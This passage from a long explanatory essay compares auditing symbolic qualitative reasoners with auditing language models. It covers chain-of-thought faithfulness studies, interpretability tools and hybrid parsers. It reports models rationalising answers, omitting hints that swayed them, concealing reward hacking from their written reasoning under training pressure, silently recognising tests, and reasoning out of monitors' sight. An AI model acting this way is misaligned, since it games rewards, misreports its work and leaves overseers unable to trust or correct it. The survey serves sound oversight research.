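The contradictions took two main forms. Sometimes a model changed its facts, for example by giving the same film a different release date in each direction. Sometimes it kept the facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river. Arcuschin and colleagues interpreted both as rationalization, in which the model picks an answer and then writes a justification for it.

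The researchers also consider another explanation, that different wording may cause a model to recall different facts and the model may then base its answer on those facts. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts alone, so recall could account for about half of them. Another 18% involved a changed argument with the same facts, which recall can't explain. The researchers reply that the changes in facts look selective, because the model gives the right value in one direction and a wrong one in the other. This is weak evidence, because their first criterion selects pairs in which the model does well in one direction and badly in the other. The overall bias towards Yes or No is harder to explain by recall, and probes of the models' internal states suggest that it is partly present before the reasoning starts.

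The two explanations differ on whether the record shows what produced the answer, which matters for an audit. If faulty recall is the cause, the paragraph about the film may accurately report the date the model used. But in either case, a reader can't reliably predict the model's answers from its written reasoning, since someone who read only the first paragraph about the river would wrongly expect a Yes to the reversed question.

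The same paper documents a different fault on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, was asked to find every positive integer $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and then concluded "after careful examination of the constraints" that there are no solutions for any $n \geq 2$. The final answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the written reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model identified the step as invalid. For all three developers tested, models with extended thinking took such shortcuts less often.

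### Why a fixed order prevents the contradiction

An explicit model could hold one latitude for each place, positive for the north and negative for the south, and define "south of" by comparing them:

$$\text{south}(x, y) \iff \text{lat}(x) < \text{lat}(y)$$

The Ajay River has a positive latitude and Salar de Arizaro a negative one, so the program answers No to the first question and Yes to the second. It can't answer Yes to both, because each latitude would have to be smaller than the other. It could answer No to both only if the latitudes were equal. Differential qualitative analysis has the same property, because reversing the order of two situations changes the sign of every difference between them.

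This guarantee covers only consistency, so a program with a wrong latitude would give consistently wrong answers. It holds only if the program has a single value for each place and no other way to reach the conclusion. It fails for Alan's two ramps, where the slope and friction links conflict.

The parser has no such guarantee. If it reads "Is X located south of Y?" correctly but reverses X and Y in the other question, the program will give the same answer to both. If it takes a film's title to mean the original in one question and the remake in the other, the release date will change, much as it did in the language models' answers. But the parser's mistake appears in the first line of a single record. Gemini's two paragraphs about the river both read well, and a reader can see the fault only by comparing them.

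### Cutting the reasoning short

Deleting the friction link from Alan's derivation removes the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a similar test on written reasoning. They let a model with 175 billion parameters reason in full, cut the text off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from what was left. If it gave the same answer with no reasoning, the text had probably not determined that answer.

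The area over a curve summarizes the results. The curve shows how often the answer after shortened reasoning matches the answer after the full reasoning. Suppose the answers match 60% of the time with no reasoning, 80% with half, and 100% with all of it. The area under the curve is then 0.8 and the area over it is 0.2. If the area over the curve is zero, cutting the reasoning never changes the answer.

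In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. The reasoning clearly affected the answer to one algebra problem, which states that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

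| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area over curve, cutting | Area over curve, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| School science, harder (ARC) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| School science, easier (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

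The tasks in the last three rows are the closest to QuaRel and QuaRTz. On those tasks, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra. This is consistent with BERT's results, since it answered most QuaRTz questions correctly without writing any reasoning. A model doesn't need to write about friction to answer a question about Alan's car, so the text it writes may have little to do with its answer.

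The written reasoning may still be true even if the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut, because the model may have made the same inference internally and then written it down. Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful, but the inspector no longer has evidence that it is.

They also found that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Their model wrote about four sentences per question, while current reasoning models often write thousands of words, so the figures don't directly apply to current models. Arcuschin and colleagues' results indicate the opposite for models with extended thinking. Still, the finding about model size suggests that the written reasoning is unlikely to affect the answer to a question as easy as the one about Alan's car.

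Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a more detailed account of how a prior answer can shape the text. They split the process into two stages:

$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q)\; P(A \mid Q, R)$$

The model first writes reasoning $R$ in response to the question $Q$, then gives an answer $A$ based on both. The direct dependence of $A$ on $Q$ matters for an audit because the model can answer from the question and ignore the reasoning it has just written. A symbolic reasoner, by contrast, works only from the logical form, so the form accounts for the whole answer.

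Wan and colleagues estimated a model's initial beliefs from the probability it gave each option without reasoning. They measured its confidence by the entropy of those probabilities, which for two options is 1 when they are evenly split and about 0.29 when one option gets 95%. They tested three small open models, focusing on Mistral-7B's answers to commonsense questions. When its initial confidence was high, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported the option with the highest initial probability. When its initial confidence was low, it more often wrote reasoning that supported one answer and then chose another.

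The submarine answer could be a failure of that second stage. But these are correlations, and easy questions may produce both confidence and short explanations without any bias.

### Planted hints

Another approach is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it when explaining its answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a procedure in which the experimenter finds a question that the model gets wrong, then adds "I think the answer is [correct option], but I'm not sure" to the prompt. If the model now gives that option and its reasoning never refers to the suggestion, the case counts as unfaithful.

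Suppose a model wrongly chooses (B) for Alan's car without the hint. With the hint, it switches to (A) and writes that cars roll further where there is less friction. This explanation is true and supports the answer, so it would pass the kind of reading that AlGhamdi and colleagues did, even though it doesn't mention that the hint changed the answer.

The best-known study of this kind, Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influenced them, according to the summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). However, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a prompt delivers the hint.

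Hint tests are good at exposing omissions in a model's written reasoning, but an omission can have more than one explanation. The hint may have prompted the model to work through the question again, and the friction argument may then have contributed to the new answer. In that case, the written reasoning is incomplete rather than invented. Some answers may also change by chance, since models often vary from one attempt to the next.

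This is hardly a concern for a symbolic reasoner, because QuaRel's logical form has no slot for someone's opinion about the answer. A hint could affect the answer only through the parser, for example by making it swap the wood and the carpet, and the swap would be visible in the logical form.

### How training changes what models write

Developers can change a model's written reasoning, sometimes without meaning to, though the tests so far treat it as a fixed property of the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. The report looks at reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

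*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that hacking was decreasing when it was increasing.

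In Google's comparison run, where the pressure no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. This was one small run, not part of any released model, and reward hacking is very different from questions about friction. But something similar could happen to any explanation that developers reward for looking good.

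In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models have little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. OpenAI found this reassuring, because models with little control can't easily hide things in their reasoning. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much more control than other models, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the test didn't yet exist.

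By November OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well a model can reason without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some changes in network design improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text that other models generated can both increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable.

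Released models show signs of this. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test models for the UK government before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

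Training can also make written reasoning more useful for monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning would tend to become less useful under other researchers' training methods, such as compressing the text, and monitoring improved in all three. Arcuschin and colleagues cite another method, verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to state what influenced them and cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

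Being informative about the output is a weaker property than faithfulness. A paragraph that ends with "so the carpet has more resistance" lets a reader predict answer (A), whatever led the model to it. Bakker and Anwar also report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which simply announcing the answer wouldn't explain. A more useful test for an auditor of qualitative questions would be whether the text also predicts the answer when the question is changed so that the car rolls further on the carpet.

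### Is it an audit trail?

Forbus argues that a chain of thought is not an audit trail of a system's reasoning and that its usefulness is therefore questionable. He cites *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A simulator checked every move in the final answers and in the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried out in its reasoning.

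On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after many failures. On puzzles beyond a certain size, it found none. As models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

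This study checks whether the steps in the text are correct, not whether they produced the answer, so it doesn't test Forbus's claim. A model could write nonsense and still base its answer on it. The closest result is the failure to carry out a supplied method, which shows that a model doesn't necessarily follow a correct procedure that is written out for it. The tests with cuts, hints and reversed questions support the claim much better.

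Critics also dispute what the puzzles show about reasoning in general. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports very high accuracy in a preliminary test where several models were asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Neither criticism concerns whether written reasoning is faithful.

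The first half of Forbus's claim still holds. In an audit trail, the total comes from the entries, so a reader who has the entries has the grounds for the total. A language model's answer sometimes comes from its written reasoning in the same way, as in the TV problem, but not always, and a reader can't tell which is the case from the text alone.

The second half doesn't follow from the first. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that reading models' reasoning will miss some misbehavior, but argue that every known oversight method does too, and that this one is promising enough to use alongside others. They also call it fragile, and the results from Google and OpenAI support this. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a similar argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, that other ways of explaining a model have the same problem with faithfulness and are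 less informative. The gains in prediction that Mayne and colleagues measured are also evidence that explanations contain information.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. If a model writes that carpet is smoother than wood and therefore has more resistance, a reader has reason to distrust its answer, even though (A) is correct. But if it writes the textbook argument, the reader still doesn't know whether a hint or a habit produced the answer.

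An inspector who rejected every answer with a faulty step above it would throw out many correct ones, because models often write wrong steps on the way to a right answer, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues' grades for QuaRTz showed. Claude also tends to find the solution to an easy puzzle and then try wrong ones, so the inspector would reject correct answers there too. To avoid this, the inspector has to work out which steps the model relied on and which it abandoned, and the text doesn't reliably show that.

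## Looking inside the network

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can record every number the network computes between the first word about Alan's car and the output "A". This record is complete, whereas the model's written reasoning can leave out what produced the answer. An inspector could also repeat the calculation and get the same result.

This is not yet an audit, because the numbers have no labels. A reader knows what line 2 of the explicit derivation, q-(friction, distance), refers to. Training sets a network's weights automatically, and nobody assigns any of them to friction or the carpet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations, the numbers a network computes along the way, as opaque when presented as raw lists. Before applying the four checks, an inspector has to find out which numbers, if any, act as a quantity, a link or a step.

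Most methods for looking inside a language model rely on a few facts about how it works. A model splits text into tokens and gives each token a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of units called neurons, which processes one list at a time. The model turns the last token's final list into a probability for every possible next token.

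### Reading a bias with a probe

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to estimate a property from a network's activations. Arcuschin and colleagues used probes to investigate why models contradict themselves on reversed questions, such as the one about the Ajay River. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 29 sets of questions about topics such as book lengths and zip codes. Each set had a "greater than" template and a "less than" template. The model leaned towards Yes on some templates and No on others.

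From the activations at a single token of the prompt, the probe had to predict how often the model answers Yes on that template. The researchers left out one set of questions at a time, trained the probe on the other 28, and tested it on the one they had left out. They scored it by the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the real share of Yes answers for a template, $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$ over all templates. A perfect probe has an FVU of 0%, and one that always predicts the average has an FVU of 100%. The best probe, at layer 44, had an FVU of 33%. For comparison, suppose three templates have Yes rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, and a probe predicts 46%, 50% and 54%. Its FVU is 72/200, or 36%. The probe correctly places the first template below the average and the third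 above it, but it predicts a difference of only 4 points from the average when the real difference is 10.

The model had not written any reasoning at that point, so some of the lean came before the reasoning. It may even have come before the question. The best probe used the activations at a colon, and the only colon in the paper's printed prompts comes just before the question. If the probe used that colon, the model had processed only the topic, such as "world places", and not the two places or the direction of the comparison.

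The 33% is probably a little high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and token. The probe also predicts an average over a template, so it can't show whether the lean determined any particular answer. And a probe can detect information in a network that has no effect on its output.

Arcuschin and colleagues propose a test for this. While the model answers, an experimenter would push its activations along the direction the probe found, or against it, and see whether the lean and the contradictions change. The researchers did not run this test, so the probe doesn't show that the lean causes the contradictions.

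### How GPT-2 computes "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did run tests of this kind, on a much simpler comparison than the one about Alan's car. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, they gave sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to the smallest version of GPT-2 and examined how it continued them. Any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. GPT-2 was already small and dated in 2023, but few comparisons are easier to follow from input to output.

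The researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. GPT-2 scored 81.7%. If it gave all its probability to two-digit years, this would mean about 91% for valid years and 9% for invalid ones.

The researchers then looked for the model's circuit, the small set of parts and connections that performs the comparison. Their method, path patching, feeds one part of the network information from a sentence in which the war starts in 1701, while the rest still processes 1732. If that part contributes to the comparison, it now favors all years above 01, and the score falls. They tried this on each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 neuron blocks.

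The circuit has two stages. In the first, seven heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. In the second, the last four neuron blocks raise the probability of later years. Two of these blocks do this for exactly the years after the start year, while the final one does it for roughly the next 50 years, a range that fits the length of most wars.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the real sentence only to its paths and the 1701 sentence to everything else. The score was 72.7%, so the circuit accounts for about 89% of the original performance. When they did the reverse, giving the 1701 sentence to the circuit and the real sentence to the rest, the score dropped to −36.6%, so the model now preferred invalid years.

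The account is less complete at the level of individual neurons. None of the 3,072 neurons in one of the blocks computes "greater than" on its own, and the ten most important do so only roughly when their effects are added together. Hanna and colleagues could not say conclusively how the blocks perform the comparison, and note that the circuit might be a lookup table of memorized years.

They also found information that was easy to read from the activations but not very important to the output. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the start years appeared in order, like the numbers on a clock. An inspector who relied on the plot alone would have wrongly concluded that the model used this ordering to compare years. Removing those dimensions barely changed the output, and removing all the information about the year that a linear formula could extract from the heads' output lowered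 the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### When the circuit is used

We can know what a circuit does without knowing when the model will use it. Hanna and colleagues tried other sentences that should be completed with a larger or smaller number. The table shows some of them, with 32 as the starting value.

| Prompt | Correct continuation | GPT-2's continuation | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | Original |
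| The price of that [luxury item] ranges from $1732 to $17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | Nearly the same |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Above 32 | Above 32 | Original plus three other parts |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | Above 32 | 32 | Different |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Below 32 | Above 32 | Original |

The fourth sentence states the comparison outright. The circuit could have solved it, but GPT-2 used other parts of the network and repeated the number. The last sentence reverses the order, but GPT-2 still used the circuit and predicted that the war started after it ended.

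GPT-2 has a mechanism for "greater than" but apparently none for "less than", whereas the explicit model of latitudes used one order for both directions. An inspector who had labeled the circuit "compares numbers" would have wrongly expected it to handle both. The researchers discovered the gap by testing the reversed sentence.

### From Dallas to Austin

A qualitative causal model can chain links together, for example from smoothness to friction to distance. The best-known evidence of a similar chain inside a language model comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas. The study examined whether Texas played a role internally or the model had simply learned to associate Dallas and capitals with Austin.

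Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neuron blocks using a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each is meant to respond to one recognizable thing. An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output.

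In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. In an explicit model, a second route like this can hide a link's role.

To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California in their place. The model answered "Sacramento". This test closely resembles editing a line in a derivation and seeing the conclusion change as predicted. It is stronger evidence for the graph than a written explanation that mentions Texas would be.

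The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason is that the graph describes the imitation, which differs from the original model. The interpretability company Goodfire measured this difference when it applied the method to GPT-2. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that the imitation had 589,824 features, 16 times as many as GPT-2 has neurons, but a token accuracy of only 59%, which Goodfire describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. The graphs mark what the imitation misses as error nodes, so an inspector can at least see how much of the influence on an answer is unexplained.

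Goodfire chose the "greater than" task to compare its features with the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found. In both, influence flows from the start year to the end of the sentence, but the details differ. The most influential feature for one of the answers promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, and its effect hardly depends on the start year. It would therefore favor 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Its activity in ordinary text alone would suggest the label "greater than", because it is most active on the later years in a list of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another feature has an effect only for start years between 6 and 14.

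Some of this difference may come from building the graph from one prompt, about a war that began in 1711. Still, two careful methods divided the same small computation into different parts, so an inspector trying to find the step where an error occurred would identify a different step with each method.

One response is to study the original neurons instead of the imitation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are easier to understand than most of the field has assumed. They find that neurons can be described briefly and that their activity is predictable, though some have more than one role. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes. If they are right, an inspector could work with the model's own units and avoid any mismatch between the model and its imitation. The difficulty in GPT-2 would remain, because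 the comparison there exists only in the combined effect of many neurons.

### Signed links in a network

None of these studies looked for a signed causal link such as q-(friction, distance). The arrows in an attribution graph can also be positive or negative, but a positive arrow means that one feature makes another more active. A network could represent "more friction, less distance" with a positive arrow from a feature for high friction to a feature for short distances, so searching the graph for negative arrows would be the wrong way to look for negative causal links.

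The Dallas experiment suggests a better test. A researcher could look for features that represent "more friction" while a model answers the question about Alan's car, replace them with features for "less friction", and see whether the answer changes from the carpet to the floor. The replacement would have to work for sleds and hockey pucks as well as toy cars, and for "stickier" as well as "rougher". Otherwise, the features might be part of a memory about cars and carpets rather than a general link.

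Even a positive result would not show that the network treats friction as the cause, because the answer about Alan's car doesn't depend on causal direction. To test that, the researcher would need to ask about an action, such as whether pushing the car harder changes the carpet's friction.

### Translating activations into text

Probes, circuits and graphs require a trained person to interpret the results. The newest methods, such as the natural language autoencoders from the first section, produce words directly. The network that describes an activation and the one that rebuilds it from the description both start as copies of the model under study. In a rhyming couplet example from Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model reached the end of the line.

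Such descriptions are useful for an audit mainly because they can reveal influences that the written reasoning omits. One test checked whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files. The descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations is some evidence that the method doesn't find such signs everywhere.

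Anthropic also tested the method in a complete investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. With the text descriptions, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Finding one reasoning step about friction is a much narrower task, so its success rate could be quite different.

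The descriptions sometimes contain mistakes. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but cannot check statements about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Such mistakes would be especially hard to notice with qualitative questions. The network that writes the descriptions is a copy of a language model, so it has presumably learned about friction too. Given an activation from the question about Alan's car, it could produce the usual explanation just because that explanation normally goes with toy cars and carpets. An accurate reconstruction would not rule this out, so an inspector would still have to change the activation and check whether the answer changes.

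The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, takes less compute and may help to find what to change. It lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by multiplying the activations by a fixed table of numbers for each layer, without generating any text. The table comes from averaging how small changes in activations affect the model at many points in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of these points add mostly noise, and improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Texas is such a concept in the Dallas prompt, and friction might be one in a question that mentions only surfaces and distances.

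### Less emphasis on complete explanations

The leading research groups have become less interested in explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The long-term aim of Anthropic's team had been to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce its behavior. An inspector would need something close to that to write out a network's answer in the manner of the five-line derivation. Lindsey reports that a full account has proved difficult.

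Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on tools that do this. But it does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Demand for these tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The teams changed priorities to do work that will be useful soon, which doesn't mean that networks are impossible to explain. Monitoring for dangerous behavior requires only a warning that something may be wrong, but someone auditing an answer about friction needs to know which step went wrong and whether the rest was sound. Monitoring could improve for years without producing a record of those steps.

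### Cost, completeness and repair

The best of these methods can test what produced an answer in a way that written reasoning can't. If replacing the network's internal representation of Texas with that of California changes its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the intermediate step affects the answer. An explicit model allows the same test on every line, and its lines account for the whole derivation. In networks, researchers have run this test on selected prompts, and some of the influence on the answer always remains unexplained.

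The methods also take very different amounts of work. A person can check the derivation for Alan's car in a minute, and checking another question takes about as long. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, and someone has to train the imitation network first and then interpret hundreds of features. Text descriptions are easier to read, but the autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. The explicit model also takes a lot of work, but earlier, when people write the links and build a parser.

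Researchers can sometimes use these tools to trace an error to a single part of the network. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced most of the drop to one feature associated with refusing requests, which kept the model's attention heads from picking up the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

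Suppressing the feature is the closest example here to correcting a wrong sign in a causal model, but the fault returns as soon as the researchers stop changing the model's activations. The feature presumably also helps the model refuse requests that it should refuse, so suppressing it everywhere could create a worse problem than it solves.

A permanent repair has to change the weights, either directly or through more training. The circuit in GPT-2 shows why a direct edit is risky. The parts that produce the sentence in which a war starts after it ends also produce the correct answers for wars that last from one year to another, so weakening them would spoil those answers too. Fixing only the error would require changing whatever activates the circuit, which the study did not identify.

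Sometimes repairing the training data is easier. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in another language to questions in English, and text descriptions of its activations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training examples responsible. Removing such examples and retraining can fix the fault, but retraining changes many weights at once, and nobody can list in advance which other answers will change. With an explicit model, people can list the answers affected by correcting a link.

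## Language models as translators for a qualitative reasoner

A symbolic reasoner can't work on the question about Alan's car until something translates the English into a logical form, and this step has caused most of the difficulty so far. Language models can read almost any English sentence, so several researchers have used them for the translation and kept the inference symbolic.

How much an inspector can find out depends on how much the language model does. The most cautious designs use it only to reword a sentence or pick a meaning from a list, while the boldest also have it write the signed links.

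### A rule-based reader with a language model as helper

Lian and Forbus gave the language model a small role in their system, which is built around CNLU (Companion Natural Language Understanding), a rule-based program from Northwestern University. CNLU applies grammar rules to a sentence, looks up the words in a lexicon, and builds a logical description from the concepts in a knowledge base called NextKB (Zhao and Forbus, 2025, *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*). When a word has several meanings, CNLU keeps them all until it has grounds for picking one.

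The lexicon entry for "cooler", for example, marks the word as a comparison, with temperature as the quantity and "less than" as the relation. CNLU copies this into its description of any sentence in which an object feels cooler, so an inspector who wonders why temperature appears there can look up the entry. If a word has no such entry, CNLU is likely to miss the comparison.

Lian and Forbus used Phi-4, a fairly small language model from Microsoft, to reword each general statement in QuaRTz into a fixed pattern that CNLU can parse more easily. For example, it turned the statement that the particles in a cooled gas move more slowly because they have less energy into "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles" and "Particles that are in cooler gas have less energy than particles".

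The odd grammar doesn't affect CNLU, but the rewording also dropped the word "because", so CNLU never receives the claim that the loss of energy slows the particles. An inspector can see this by comparing the two versions, since both are in English, but couldn't detect it from CNLU's output alone.

Phi-4 also helps to extend the lexicon. When a comparative adjective has no suitable entry, CNLU first tries its root form, so "denser" leads to "dense" and then to density. If that fails, Phi-4 supplies an opposite, such as "farther" for "closer", which leads to distance. If the opposite also fails, CNLU tries the opposite's root, which here would be "far".

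At each stage, Phi-4 judges whether the quantity fits the statement. If a statement describes an electromagnet becoming "stronger", the candidates include effectiveness, expertise and strength, and Phi-4 should accept only strength. It then decides whether the adjective means more or less of the quantity, and the system stores the result as a new entry.

A stored mistake about a word affects every later sentence that contains it. If Phi-4 interpreted "closer" as more distance, CNLU would use that interpretation until someone corrected the entry. The correction takes a single edit, as it does for a wrong link in a causal model, but the entry doesn't show why Phi-4 produced that interpretation.

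The edit also requires someone who understands the system. Nakos, Kuthalam and Forbus (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Natural Language Debugging*, say that people can examine and correct hand-built language systems, which they count as an advantage, but that upkeep is a challenge because debugging is complex and takes so much expertise. McShane, Oruganti and colleagues are trying to reduce the work in a similar way. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, they have a language model propose lexicon entries when their symbolic interpreter runs into a gap.

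### Recovering quantities and signs

Lian and Forbus's system built 28 new lexicon entries from 282 QuaRTz training statements, and the two researchers judged all 28 reasonable. They then tested several versions of the system on 81 other statements. Each version had to list the quantities in a statement and give each one a sign. For "When particles move more slowly, temperature is lower and an object feels cooler", the expected output is speed (−) and temperature (−).

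Each expected quantity gets a weight $w$, which is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a near match and 0 for a miss. If $c$ is 1 when the sign is right and 0 otherwise, the scores for a statement with $n$ expected quantities are

$$\text{QC} = \frac{\sum w}{n} \qquad \text{CSA} = \frac{\sum w\,c}{\sum w} \qquad \text{OP} = \frac{\sum w + \sum w\,c}{2n}$$

QC is quantity coverage, CSA is the accuracy of the signs on matched quantities, and OP combines the two. Suppose a statement describes squeezing a gas into a smaller volume, which leaves its particles less space to move. The expected output is volume (−) and space (−), but a system answers volume (−) and size (−). "Size" is a near match for "space" and gets half credit, so QC is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Both signs are right, so CSA is 1 and OP is also 0.75. If the system had answered size (+), CSA would fall to 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 and OP to 2.5/4 ≈ 0.63.

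The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100.

| System | QC | CSA | OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLU alone | 16.05 | 90.00 | 11.78 |
| CNLU with new lexicon entries | 22.33 | 91.05 | 17.44 |
| CNLU with rewording | 26.60 | 94.44 | 22.62 |
| CNLU with both | 34.67 | 90.76 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 95.21 | 87.88 |

Under these formulas, sign errors can put OP at most (100 − CSA)/2 points below QC. That limit is about 4.5 points for the lexicon row and 2.8 for the rewording row, but the reported gaps are 4.9 and 4.0. The OP column is therefore inconsistent with the QC and CSA columns, which are safer to rely on.

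Adding Phi-4 more than doubled CNLU's coverage, but the best hybrid still missed about two thirds of the required content, while Phi-4 alone missed about a tenth. Both setups used the same language model, so most of the loss must come from the rewording and from CNLU's difficulty parsing the reworded text. Prior exposure to QuaRTz may have raised both scores.

A reasoner can pass a sign along a link only if it has both ends. If CNLU recovers only the pollutants from a statement about pollutants and air quality, the reasoner can't use the statement. The hybrid fully recovered at most 28 of the 81 statements, because any more would have raised its average coverage above 34.67. The averages don't show the exact number.

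All the systems have a sign accuracy of 90 to 95%, but each figure covers only the quantities that the system found. Small differences matter more than they seem to, because one wrong sign in a statement reverses the link. If a statement has two quantities and errors are independent, the best hybrid would get the link right about 83% of the time and Phi-4 about 91%, including cases where two errors cancel.

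An auditor would also want to know whether a system lists quantities that aren't in the statement or misidentifies which quantity is the cause, but the scores penalize neither error.

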